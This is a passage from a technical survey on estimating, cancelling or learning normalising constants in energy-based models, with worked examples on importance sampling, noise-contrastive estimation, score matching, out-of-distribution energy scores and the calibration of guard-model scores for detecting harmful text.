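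Neal also analyses how much computation the method needs, assuming that the moves in step 5 produce an independent draw each time. The number of intermediate distributions then needs to grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, while the computation needed for plain importance sampling grows exponentially. For the hundred-dimensional example with σ = 2, his analysis gives about 113 steps and a relative second moment of about 2.7, compared with a relative second moment of 9 × 10¹⁷ for a single jump.

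AIS fails when the chains miss a mode, a region of high probability that small moves cannot easily reach from elsewhere. In one of Neal's tests, the target had six dimensions and two peaks. The narrower peak held two-thirds of the probability but barely affected the early intermediate distributions. By the time it became important, most runs had settled around the other peak and could not cross over, so only 27 of 1,000 runs ended in the narrower one.

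Those 27 runs had very high weights, which compensated for their rarity. The estimate from all 1,000 runs was 0.000766, with a standard error of 0.000127, and the true value was 0.000744. Neal also considered using only 100 runs, which would have had about a 7% chance of all missing the larger mode. A set of 100 runs that missed it gave an estimate of 0.000228 with a standard error of 0.000020, which put the estimate more than 25 standard errors below the true value. Using two or four times as many intermediate distributions made little difference, because just as few runs reached the larger mode.

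The standard error was misleadingly small because it reflected only the modes the runs had found. A second method may not expose the mistake either. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, report that very different algorithms can agree closely and still be far from the true value.

*Characterization of Phase Transitions with the Annealed Importance Sampling Algorithm* (2026) reports the same tendency in a trained neural model. It compares two versions of AIS on a restricted Boltzmann machine, a two-layer energy model, trained on images of handwritten digits. At low temperatures (high β), one version gave systematically lower values of log Z than the other. Exact values were not available for this model, but in every earlier test where they were, the higher estimate had been correct.

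### Bridge sampling

AIS goes from a simple distribution to a complicated one. Bridge sampling instead uses draws from two distributions to estimate the ratio of their normalising constants, which can be enough for comparing two models. Meng and Wong (1996), in *Simulating Ratios of Normalizing Constants via a Simple Identity*, base it on the equation

Z₁/Z₂ = E₂[f₁·α] / E₁[f₂·α].

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two sets of weights, E₁ and E₂ are averages over draws from the first and second distributions, and α is almost any function of the output. Setting α to 1/f₂ gives ordinary importance sampling. The best α gives the most influence to outputs that are reasonably probable under both distributions, but it depends on the unknown ratio. Meng and Wong therefore start with a guess, estimate the ratio, use the result to improve α, and repeat. They prove that this procedure converges to a single answer.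 With many independent draws, this answer is as accurate as one based on the best α.

In the hundred-dimensional example, plain importance sampling needs about 9 × 10¹⁷ draws to bring the typical error down to the size of Z. Bridge sampling with the simple choice α = 1/√(f₁f₂) needs about 2 × 10¹⁰, according to Meng and Wong's error formula. That is still too many for most purposes, and Neal's later *Estimating Ratios of Normalizing Constants Using Linked Importance Sampling* notes that bridge sampling also requires intermediate distributions on difficult problems.

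The method fails if the two distributions have no outputs in common and is unreliable if they share only a few. It also requires representative draws from both. For an energy model, those draws usually come from Markov chains, and chains that miss a mode distort the estimated ratio, as they do an AIS estimate.

### Sequential Monte Carlo for language models

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) builds many texts at once, one token at a time. At each step it extends every partial text by a token, weights each one, and then resamples them, copying those with high weights and dropping the others. The estimate of Z is the product of the average weights from all the steps. Like the AIS estimate, it is unbiased.

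It is hard to tell which partial texts are promising, because a reward model or toxicity classifier may give a meaningful score only to a complete reply. Zhao and colleagues use twisted SMC, which adds a twist function that scores partial texts by how they are likely to end. The ideal twist is the average potential over the base model's possible completions of the text. For toxic stories, this is the probability that a story with this opening will turn out toxic.

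The ideal twist for an opening is the average of the ideal twists for its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities for the next token. This resembles the forward recursion for chains, but it runs backwards from complete texts and needs a separate value for every possible opening. Because there are too many openings to tabulate, Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the values.

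On the toxic-story task, resampling with a learned twist gave accurate estimates with enough samples, even when the base model proposed the tokens. The twist can also shape the proposal, by multiplying the base model's probability for each next token by the twist's value for the resulting text. The products are easy to normalise because the sum runs only over the vocabulary. This proposal gave tight estimates with orders of magnitude fewer samples. Resampling neither helped nor hurt when used with it.

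The estimate is unbiased even with a poor twist, since the final step uses the real potential. However, a poor twist can make SMC drop every text of a certain kind long before its score becomes clear. If the twist gives low values to stories that begin pleasantly and turn toxic at the end, resampling will usually remove them, and most estimates will leave out their share of Z, as when a sampler misses a mode. Training the twist also takes extra computation. The experiments used small models and short texts, so they don't show how well the method works on long conversations with current systems.

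### Why estimates of log Z are usually too low

Taking the logarithm of an unbiased estimate of Z gives a biased estimate of log Z. Suppose a method returns one-tenth of the true Z nine times out of ten, and 9.1 times the true Z otherwise. The average is right, since 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 9.1 = 1. But the logarithm is 2.3 too low nine times out of ten and 2.2 too high otherwise, so on average it is 1.85 too low. The logarithm of any unbiased estimate that varies is too low on average, because the log function grows more slowly at larger values (Jensen's inequality).

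Large overestimates are also rare. Markov's inequality implies that the log of an unbiased, non-negative estimate of Z exceeds log Z by more than b with a probability below exp(−b), which is under 14% for an error of 2 and under 1% for an error of 5. There is no matching limit on underestimates. Grosse and colleagues note that an unbiased estimate can be far too low almost every time, because occasional huge values bring up the average.

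A probability is a weight divided by Z, so underestimating Z makes the estimated probability of every output too high. If the sampling missed half of Z, these estimates would add up to 2. But when Z is itself the probability of a toxic reply, underestimating it makes toxic replies seem too rare, so an operator who uses too few samples will usually conclude that the model is safer than it is.

Averaging several poor estimates doesn't necessarily help. Grosse and colleagues ran each of their methods 25 times. Combining the runs improved the AIS and SMC estimates when the individual runs were already fairly accurate, but made little difference otherwise. They recommend using a fixed amount of computation for a few accurate runs, although they mention other problems in which averaging many runs worked well.

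### Bounding log Z from above

Grosse and colleagues run the annealing in reverse to obtain an estimate that is too high on average. They start with an exact sample from the target distribution and move step by step towards the simple starting distribution, again accumulating a weight. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z₀/Z. Because Z is in the denominator, the resulting estimate of log Z tends to be too high. Forward and reverse runs together bracket the true value, and both estimates converge to it as the number of intermediate distributions grows.

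The exact sample is hard to find. Grosse and colleagues study a normalising constant called the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of a dataset after summing over a model's unknown parameters and hidden variables. They generate parameters and hidden variables at random and simulate a dataset from them, so those values are an exact sample from the distribution they need. This doesn't work for real data, for which they knew of no way to get accurate upper bounds. A large model's training images aren't exact samples either, because they come from the world rather than from the model's distribution.

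Zhao and colleagues extend the two-sided bound to SMC for language models. For toxic stories, they sample from the base model until a story meets the criterion, which gives an exact sample but can be very slow. An exact sample is easier to get when the task is to fill in a missing passage. The base model writes 25 tokens, and they treat the last 10 as given. The first 15 are then an exact sample of the text that could have come before those 10.

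Even a reverse run started from an exact sample can fail to reveal a mode that the forward runs missed. In Neal's two-peak example, the reverse run has a two-thirds chance of starting in the larger peak. Its estimate would then be well above the true Z, and the large gap from forward runs that missed that peak would reveal the problem. But one time in three, the sample comes from the smaller peak, and the forward and reverse estimates would both be about a third of the true Z. This is consistent with the theory, under which an error of five or more in log Z is very unlikely but errors of one or two can occur fairly often. Using independent exact samples makes this misleading agreement less likely.

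Grosse and colleagues used the bounds to measure the accuracy of several methods on small datasets of 50 data points in 25 dimensions. The longest forward and reverse AIS runs always agreed to within 1 nat, the unit of natural logarithms, so the researchers took the average of the two as the true value. The table gives the typical errors, in nats, of shorter runs. Nested sampling, in the last column, works through regions of increasingly high likelihood.

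| Model of the data | AIS | SMC | Nested sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 7.0 in 38 seconds | 4.6 in 10 seconds | 5.7 in 51 seconds |
| Low-rank matrix | 8.6 in 1.6 seconds | Never below 10 | Never below 10 |
| Binary attributes | 7.5 in 16.5 minutes | 4.7 in 69 minutes | 9.0 in 15 minutes |

No method was the fastest on all three, but AIS was accurate on each when given enough steps, and Grosse and colleagues suggest trying it first. They consider an error below 10 nats good enough for telling different types of model apart, because the log-likelihoods of those types often differ by tens of nats.

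### The effect on combined odds

Probabilities of harm require much greater accuracy. Suppose that an operator trains one energy model on harmful texts and another on harmless ones. If each energy already includes its β, the log-likelihood ratio for a text x is

log LR = E_harmless(x) − E_harmful(x) + log Z_harmless − log Z_harmful.

An error in either log Z shifts the log-odds of harm by the same amount. If the estimate of log Z for the harmful model is too low by 2, the odds of harm are too high by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and a true probability of 50% becomes 88%. The same error in the harmless model's log Z would turn 50% into 12%.

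| log Z of the harmful model too low by | Odds of harm multiplied by | A true 50% becomes | A true 0.1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 13% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 96% |

An error of 10 nats, the limit that Grosse and colleagues set for telling types of model apart, would make an almost certainly harmless text look almost certainly harmful. Their longest runs agreed to within 1 nat, but even an error of that size could make the odds wrong by a factor of 2.7. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) notes more generally that the accuracy of any inference from an energy model depends on the accuracy and uncertainty of its estimated Z.

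Equal errors in the two log Z terms would cancel, but an operator has no reason to expect the errors to be equal. The sampler might miss a mode in one model and find every mode in the other. Multiplying several energy models doesn't avoid the problem, because the product has its own Z.

If each model has a single Z, the estimation error is the same for every text. The two models still rank texts correctly, but their evidence will count for too much or too little relative to another monitor's. When Z depends on the prompt, as it does for replies from a language model, the error can differ between prompts. The ranking can then be wrong, because badly underestimating Z for one prompt can make a reply to it look more probable than a reply to another prompt when it is actually less probable.

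## When the normalising constant can be learned, cancelled or absorbed

Sampling estimates of the normalising constant Z can be badly wrong, but many uses of energies don't need these estimates. Z cancels in some comparisons, and in others it reduces to a single number that an operator can fit on labelled cases. Some training methods learn Z along with the energies.

### When Z cancels

The Gibbs formula in log form is log P(y | x) = −β·E(y, x) − log Z(x). The table shows what happens to the last term in five common tasks.

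| Task | What remains of Z | Does the operator need it? |
|---|---|---|
| One model compares two outputs for the same input | log Z(x) − log Z(x) = 0 | No |
| Several models' weighted energies rank outputs for the same input | Σ wₖ·log Zₖ(x), the same for every output | No |
| One model compares outputs for two different inputs | log Z(x₁) − log Z(x₂) | Yes |
| One model gives the probability of an output | log Z(x) | Yes |
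| Two models, one of harmful and one of harmless texts, give the odds of harm | log Z_harmless − log Z_harmful, the same for every text | Only the difference |

Direct preference optimisation, which trains language models on human choices between answers, relies on the cancellation in the first row. For the second row, the weighted sum of the models' log-probabilities is

Σ wₖ·log Pₖ(y | x) = −Σ wₖβₖ·Eₖ(y, x) − Σ wₖ·log Zₖ(x).

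The last sum shifts every output's total by the same amount, so it cannot change the ranking. The weights can change the ranking, and the energies don't determine what the weights should be. Suppose one model gives two replies energies of 1 and 3, while another gives them 20 and 10. With equal weights the totals are 21 and 13, so the second reply ranks first because its total is lower. If the second model has a tenth of the first one's weight, the totals are 3 and 4, and the first reply ranks first.

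When outputs belong to different inputs, the one with lower energy may not have the higher probability. In the earlier example with energies of 1, 2 and 4, the first output has a probability of 0.71. If all three outputs for another input have an energy of 0.5, each has a probability of one third, which is less than half that of the first output despite the lower energy.

### Absorbing the constants into an intercept

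The last row of the table is the most useful for detecting harm. Let D(x) = E_harmless(x) − E_harmful(x), with β already included in each energy. Adding the prior log-odds to the log-likelihood ratio from the previous section gives

log-odds of harm = D(x) + [log Z_harmless − log Z_harmful + log prior odds].

The three terms in the brackets don't depend on the text, so an operator who fits a logistic regression of harm on D(x) gets them together as the intercept, without knowing any of them separately. The fitted slope corrects D(x) if both energies are too large or too small by the same factor. An operator who only wants to flag texts can skip the regression and choose a threshold on D(x), since an unknown constant only shifts the threshold.

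The intercept includes the base rate of the labelled cases. Suppose a labelled set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1.5. A text with D = 4 then has log-odds of 2.5, or a 92% probability of harm. In traffic where one text in 1,000 is harmful, the operator adds log(1/999), or −6.9, to the log-odds, and the probability falls to 1.2%.

Labels can be used to estimate this number with far less effort than sampling. If the operator already knows the slope, n labelled cases give the intercept a standard error of at least 2/√n, so 400 cases could bring it down to 0.1. Getting that low requires cases with a probability of harm near 50%, because a text with a 99.9% probability carries only about 1/250 as much information about the intercept as one at 50%.

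A single intercept works only if each model's normalising constant, Z, is the same for every prompt. If Z varies between prompts, the intercept can correct only for Z's average effect.

Ignoring the constants can make a classifier much less accurate. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl and colleagues (2019) trained a joint model of images and labels on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. All the classes shared one constant, Z, which cancels when the model compares labels for an image, and the model classified 92.9% of images correctly. An earlier model, which had a separate energy function and unknown constant for each class, classified 49.1% correctly. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained their own model that way, its accuracy fell to 30.1%. Fitting an intercept for each class on labelled images could correct for the nine unknown differences between constants,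 but not for other errors in the energies.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

If one of the two distributions is already normalised, its log Z is zero, and the fitted intercept reveals the other's constant. Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) uses this to train an energy model and learn its Z at the same time. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

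1. Collect N samples of data, such as harmful texts.
2. Choose a noise distribution q that has a known density and is easy to sample, and draw νN samples from it.
3. Mix the two sets, labelling each sample as data or noise.
4. Write the model's log density as log p(u) = −E(u) + c, where c is a free parameter.
5. Use log p(u) − log q(u) − log ν as a classifier's logit for "data".
6. Train the classifier with the logistic loss, adjusting c and the parameters of E together.

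The logit in step 5 comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a sample u is data as p(u) / (p(u) + ν·q(u)). The best possible classifier therefore learns the true log density ratio. Adding log q(u) and log ν to its logit recovers the log density of the data, and c ends up equal to −log Z.

In an example with energies 1, 2 and 4, the noise gives each of the three outputs a probability of 1/3, and there are as many noise samples as data samples. The first output makes up 70.5% of the data and 33.3% of the noise, so its correct logit is log(0.705/0.333) = 0.75. The model's logit for it is −1 + c + 1.10. Setting the two equal gives c = 0.65, which matches the exact value, −log 0.5215.

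Maximum likelihood cannot learn c in this way, because raising c increases the likelihood of the data without limit (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*). In NCE, raising c also makes the classifier more likely to mistake noise for data, so the loss has a minimum at a finite value of c.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove that the estimates converge to the true values as the data grow, provided that the model can represent the data distribution and the noise covers every region where data occur. They recommend using noise that resembles the data in some respect, such as its correlations, and as many noise samples as is practical. For a model that is already normalised, noise with the same distribution as the data gives estimates with twice the smallest possible variance when there is one noise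 sample per data point (ν = 1), and 1.1 times the smallest possible variance when there are ten (ν = 10).

According to *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling*, NCE with fixed energies gives the same estimate of Z as optimal bridge sampling. In the review's equations, Z enters the classifier only as the product νZ, where ν is the number of noise samples per data sample. Recording ν at half its true value therefore makes the estimate of Z twice its true value, just as a wrong base rate distorts an intercept.

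### Why easy noise ruins the estimate

If the noise is random words and the data are ordinary sentences, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly without learning much about sentences. Suppose the correct logit for a sentence is 30 but the classifier gives 15. Its loss on that sentence is about 0.0000003, so training barely corrects the logit, even though the estimated density ratio is too low by a factor of e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million.

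Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. They measured the gap between data and noise by the KL divergence, which is the average log density ratio over the data, and found that estimates typically fail when it exceeds about 20 nats. Estimates can also be poor below that level. In one of their examples, the data came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one millionth, and the noise from one with a standard deviation of 1. The divergence is only about 13 nats by the standard formula, but the estimate was far off even with 10,000 samples and only one parameter to fit.

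In the same example, Rhodes and colleagues needed exponentially more samples for each equal reduction in error. They had searched a grid of parameter values for the lowest loss, so the training algorithm did not cause the error. Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) prove in *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation* that badly chosen noise also makes the loss very flat, which slows training. They also prove that their exponential loss, combined with a modified form of gradient descent, fixes this for certain simple families of distributions. However, this fix only addresses optimisation, and Rhodes and colleagues' example shows that a shortage of samples alone can make the estimate inaccurate.

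Rhodes and colleagues' remedy resembles annealed importance sampling. They create a chain of intermediate datasets by gradually mixing data samples with noise samples, then train a separate classifier to distinguish each dataset from the next. Multiplying the estimated density ratios gives the ratio of data to noise. With the same 10,000 samples, this nearly recovered the correct answer. Each classifier trains on only two adjacent datasets, but all of them must later score the same input. This caused no trouble in their experiments, although they say it needs more analysis.

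Choosing the noise remains a practical obstacle. *Generalised Score Matching on Convex Domains* (2026) describes the choice as hard and mentions a version of NCE that generates noise from the observed data. Such noise can be as close to the data as the designer likes, but training may no longer estimate the normalising constant, Z. In an example from *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (Song and Kingma, 2021), the noise consists of data points shifted by a fixed amount. The classifier then compares the model's density at a point with its density at the shifted point, so Z cancels and cannot be learned.

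### Recent ways of learning the constant

Senetaire, Jeha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Energy-Based Models by Self-normalising the Likelihood*, also train one extra number, b, to equal log Z, but they keep maximum likelihood as the goal. Their method rests on the identity

log Z = minimum over b of (Z·e^(−b) + b − 1).

Replacing log Z with the expression in brackets makes the training objective linear in Z. An unbiased sampling estimate of Z then gives an unbiased estimate of the objective, which avoids the error from taking the logarithm of a noisy estimate. The best b is log Z. On small artificial datasets, the method reached a higher log-likelihood than NCE for a funnel (−1.81 against −2.04) and a checkerboard, but a slightly lower log-likelihood for a pinwheel.

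Senetaire and colleagues present the method as free of NCE's dependence on the noise distribution, which is true of its optimum. Training still estimates Z by importance sampling, though, and so needs a good proposal distribution. When Z depends on the input, they replace b with a function b(x), which requires training another network. An operator comparing replies to different prompts would need this version.

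*Contrastive Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models* (2026) uses NCE's classification loss as the likelihood in a Bayesian analysis. This gives a joint distribution over Z and the model's other parameters, so an operator gets a range of plausible values for Z as well as an estimate.

### Self-normalised training

Another approach is to train the model so that Z is close to 1 and then ignore it. Self-normalised training does this by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

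−log P(y | x) + α·(log Z(x))².

The positive number α sets the strength of the penalty. When log Z(x) is close to zero for every input, −β·E(y, x) is close to a log-probability, and the operator can compare outputs across inputs without further calculation. A flexible model need not lose accuracy, because ordinary training leaves an offset free for each input and the penalty only fixes that offset. With a less flexible model, it may be impossible to bring log Z(x) close to zero for every input. For example, if two labels have energies of −ηx and +ηx, then Z at β = 1 is exp(ηx) + exp(−ηx), which is at least 2, so log Z(x) is at least log 2.

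*On the accuracy of self-normalized log-linear models* (2015) calls a model self-normalised on a set of inputs if log Z is zero for all of them, and measures approximate self-normalisation by the mean square of log Z. The mean square can be small even when a few inputs have large errors. If log Z is 2 for one input in a hundred and zero for the rest, the mean square is only 0.04, but the unnormalised probabilities for that input are too high by a factor of 7.4. Errors could be even larger on inputs unlike the training data.

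The penalty saves computation when the model is in use, but training still requires computing Z, which is impractical for whole texts. NCE avoids this computation. Song and Kingma explain that a flexible model can be trained with c fixed at zero, and the energies then adjust until Z is close to 1. NCE still works only if the noise is good enough.

### Score matching

Score matching avoids computing Z by fitting only the slope of the log density. Since log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, differentiating with respect to x removes log Z. Statisticians call this derivative the score, a narrower meaning than the word has elsewhere in this subject.

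The slope of the true density is unknown, but integration by parts removes it from the objective. In one dimension, training minimises the average over the data of

½·E′(x)² − E″(x).

Song and Kingma print a plus sign before the second derivative, but their definition of energy requires a minus. For E(x) = a·x²/2 and data with mean 0 and variance v, the average is ½a²v − a, which is smallest at a = 1/v, the correct value for a normal distribution. The method therefore finds the scale of the energies as well as their shape, but adding any constant to E would not change the result.

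The missing constant is a bigger problem when the data form separate clusters. Song and Kingma consider a mixture of two clusters with probabilities π and 1 − π. If the clusters don't overlap, the slope inside each is the same for any π, so score matching cannot recover π. In a model of harmful texts, fraud and weapons advice might form two such clusters, each in effect with its own unknown constant, and a single fitted intercept could not correct both. Adding noise at several scales helps, because heavy noise makes the clusters overlap.

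The basic method also needs continuous data. It suits a chatbot's internal activations better than its text, although extensions to discrete data exist.

### Energy scores for unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on one kind of input may give confident answers on another. Grathwohl and colleagues showed how to get an energy for the input itself from an ordinary classifier's logits f₁(x) to f_K(x):

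E(x) = −log Σ exp(fᵢ(x)).

The sum is the normalising constant of the softmax over labels for that input. If the logits also define a density over inputs, then log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, where Z is a second constant that covers all possible inputs. Z is the same for every x, so an operator can set a threshold on the energy without knowing Z. High energy then means the input is improbable under the model. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses this construction.

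Inputs with the same softmax probabilities can have different energies. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give the same label probabilities as logits of 5, −3 and −4, but the energies are about −10 and −5. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The top label had a probability of 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for an image of a house number, which the classifier had not seen in training, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

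With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and thresholds that accepted 95% of them, the energy score misclassified 33.0% of images from six unfamiliar sets as familiar, compared with 51.0% for the softmax probability. With CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures were 73.6% and 80.4%. However, in two of the six CIFAR-10 comparisons, the softmax probability separated familiar from unfamiliar images better on average over all thresholds.

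Ordinary classifier training does not guarantee that the energy tracks the density of the inputs, although Liu, Owens and colleagues describe the two as provably aligned. The training loss depends only on the label probabilities, so it leaves each input's offset free. Grathwohl and colleagues remove this freedom by also training the model on the probability of the inputs. Without that step, the usefulness of the energy score depends on the classifier and has to be tested. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found that energy worked best for one image classifier, while the softmax probability or the largest logit worked best for others. These tests all used images, so they are weak evidence about guard models. An unfamiliar input is also not necessarily harmful.

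An operator can add the energies of two classifiers without knowing their normalising constants, because a threshold on the total absorbs log Z₁ + log Z₂. The constants would matter if the operator compared the two energies to see which model assigns an input higher density. Even the number of classes shifts the energy. If every logit is zero, the energy is −2.3 with ten classes and −6.9 with a thousand.

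The main obstacle to adding energies is their scale. If one model's energies vary by 10 from input to input and the other's by 0.5, the first will decide almost every case. Several recent methods adjust for such differences:

- *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) standardises the energy and a second score on familiar data before combining them.
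- *TriScore* (2026) first subtracts each class's average logit, because training can leave some classes with higher logits on every input.
- *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that the largest logit increasingly dominates the energy as a classifier's internal features grow. Two classifiers with features of different sizes may therefore be measuring different things.

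Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs gives the energy a clearer meaning. Liu, Owens and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier to push familiar images below one energy margin, m_in, and unfamiliar ones above another, m_out. This reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 33.0% to 3.3%. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal energy after such training is

E(x) = p·m_in + (1 − p)·m_out,

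where p is the probability that x came from the familiar training set rather than the unfamiliar one. With margins of −25 and −5, an energy of −15 means that p is 50%. A second model with margins of −10 and −2 would express the same probability as −6. Adding −15 and −6 would make little sense, but an operator who knows the margins can convert both energies to probabilities first. Those probabilities still need adjusting for the base rate of unfamiliar inputs in real traffic.

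## Calibration maps fitted on labelled cases

A calibration map is a function that turns one model's score into a probability. To fit one, an operator runs the model on labelled cases and picks the function that best predicts the labels from the scores. The model should not have trained on these cases, because a model usually separates its training cases better than new ones. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) warn in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* that reusing the training cases can make calibration look better than it is.

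The table lists four common maps. In it, s is the score, z is a score in logits, and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

| Map | Probability of harm | Numbers to fit | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | σ(a·s + b) | 2 | The log-odds of harm change in a straight line with the score |
| Temperature scaling | σ(z/T) | 1 | The logit has the right zero point but the wrong scale |
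| Isotonic regression | A step function | One per step | The probability never falls as the score rises |
| Beta calibration | σ(a·ln s − b·ln(1 − s) + c) | 3 | Scores between 0 and 1 follow a beta distribution in each class |

In normal use, all four maps preserve the order of the scores, except that isotonic regression can create ties. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that any threshold on the new probabilities then flags the same cases as some threshold on the old scores. So calibration can't make a monitor better at separating harmful cases from harmless ones, but it puts the monitor's scores in a unit that other monitors can share.

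### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Platt scaling is exactly right when harmful and harmless cases both have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, d. If the two means are μ₁ and μ₀, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at score s is

[(μ₁ − μ₀)/d²] × [s − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2],

which is a straight line in s.

Platt scaling can fail badly when the scores of harmful and harmless cases have different spreads. Suppose harmful cases average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, while harmless cases average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The likelihood ratio of harmful to harmless rises to 9 at a score of 4, then falls to 2 at a score of 6 and 0.02 at a score of 8. A score of 8 is therefore strong evidence that a case is harmless, but Platt scaling would give it a higher probability of harm than a score of 4.

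In a labelled set of only a few dozen cases, the scores can also separate the two classes perfectly by chance. A steeper slope then always fits better, and the map turns into a jump from 0 to 1. Platt prevented this by fitting to softened labels. With 20 harmful cases, for example, the target for each is 21/22, or about 0.95, instead of 1.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single fitted parameter, the temperature T = 1/β. Suppose a guard model gives every verdict a confidence of 0.97, a logit of 3.48, but is right only 80% of the time. A probability of 0.80 has a logit of 1.39, so the best T is 3.48/1.39, or about 2.5. The verdicts stay the same because dividing a logit by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

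Temperature scaling's single parameter is easy to fit, but it cannot correct a guard that leans towards one verdict. Suppose the same guard returns "unsafe" and "safe" equally often, and is right in 61% of its "unsafe" verdicts and 99% of its "safe" ones. Temperature scaling would give both verdicts a confidence of 0.80. Platt scaling could match both rates, with a slope of 0.72 and an intercept of −2.07.

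### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression drops the assumption of a straight line or any other particular shape. The usual algorithm, pooling adjacent violators, works as follows:

1. Sort the labelled cases by score and treat each as its own group, with a probability of 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is harmless.
2. Look for two neighbouring groups where the one with lower scores has the higher probability.
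3. Merge them, and set the new group's probability to its share of harmful cases.
4. Repeat until the probability never falls as the score rises.

Suppose eight cases, sorted from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The third and fourth labels are in the wrong order, so those cases merge into a group with a probability of 1/2. This is higher than the fifth case's 0, so the fifth case joins the group and the probability falls to 1/3. The final probabilities are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1, 1.

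The fitted map matches these eight cases as well as any non-decreasing function can, but it partly fits noise. It gives the top three cases a probability of 1 based on three labels. A probability of 1 means infinite odds, which no finite evidence from another monitor could outweigh. The flat steps also assign the same probability to different scores, so an operator who can review only a few of the top cases should choose them by their original scores. With thousands of labels in the relevant range, these problems shrink and the map's flexibility becomes an advantage.

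### Beta calibration

Beta calibration suits guard models whose scores are already probabilities. A beta density is proportional to a power of s times a power of 1 − s, so the log ratio of two such densities has the form in the table. With c = 0, setting a = b = 1 leaves every score unchanged, and setting a = b = 1/T gives temperature scaling.

Because a and b can differ, the map can correct high and low scores by different amounts. With a = 1, b = 0.4 and c = 0, a score of 0.97 becomes 0.80 while a score of 0.03 stays at 0.03. Temperature scaling always moves these two scores by equal amounts. These settings would suit a guard that is overconfident only when it labels something unsafe.

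Scores of exactly 0 or 1 make the logarithms infinite, so an operator has to move them slightly inward before fitting. This adjustment can't separate cases to which the guard gave the same score. The reasoning guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* put almost all its scores at 0 or 1. It kept only about a tenth of its recall when limited to a 1% false-alarm rate, and a calibration map could not have recovered the rest.

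### From scores to likelihood ratios

An operator can estimate a likelihood ratio directly by dividing the density of a score among harmful cases by its density among harmless ones. For example, if the densities around a probe score of 2.0 are 0.20 and 0.01 per unit of score, the ratio is 20, as in the opening example. At these densities, a band half a unit wide would contain 10% of harmful cases and 0.5% of harmless ones.

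The smaller density is the less reliable estimate. Among 1,000 harmless labelled cases, only about five would fall in the band. A count of five is consistent with a true average between about 1.6 and 11.7, so the likelihood ratio could be from about 9 to 60, even if the harmful density were known exactly. Smoothing the densities reduces this noise but makes the result depend on how much the operator smooths.

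The other route starts from a fitted calibration map and removes the prior log-odds:

log LR = fitted logit − log(N₁/N₀),

where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless cases in the calibration set. With 200 harmful cases and 800 harmless ones, the prior odds are 1 to 4. If the map gives a score a probability of 0.833, the odds are 5 to 1, and dividing by the prior odds again gives a likelihood ratio of 20. This avoids estimating two densities, but it brings in the assumptions of the map.

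Forensic scientists routinely use this method. They report how strongly a piece of evidence supports one account over another, and the court decides how plausible each account was beforehand. Speaker recognition systems similarly compare two recordings and return a likelihood ratio for "same speaker" against "different speakers", which a bank and a police force can each combine with their own base rate.

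*Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (McCarthy, van Zandwijk and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to step counts and other records that iPhones derive from their motion sensors. Volunteers carried four phones during 19 activities, such as running, climbing stairs and travelling by car, and a machine-learning model scored the records for each minute. For each pair of activities, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to the scores, converted the results to odds, and divided by the ratio of the two activities in the training data to get a likelihood ratio. An expert could then testify, for example, that the records are fifty times more likely if the owner was driving than if sitting at home. The method gave useful likelihood ratios for 167 of the 171 pairs.

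McCarthy and colleagues put all of a person's data in either the training set or the validation set. Operators of monitors have a similar reason to keep all the cases from one user, or one attack method, on the same side of the split. McCarthy and colleagues were less cautious when they fitted the logistic curve, because they used scores from the model's own training data, which could make the probabilities overconfident. Testing on other people would expose any overconfidence, but a separate calibration set would have been more likely to prevent it.

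### Correcting for a different base rate

Calibration sets often contain far more harmful cases than ordinary traffic does. Let π be the base rate in the calibration set and π′ the base rate in use. The operator swaps the old prior log-odds for the new:

logit(p′) = logit(p) − logit(π) + logit(π′).

Suppose a map fitted on a balanced set gives a case a probability of 90%. The prior odds were even, so the likelihood ratio is 9. If the event actually occurs once in 1,000 cases, the odds become 9 × 1/999, or about 0.009, and the probability falls to 0.9%. A case would need a probability of 99.9% on the balanced set to reach 50% at this lower rate.

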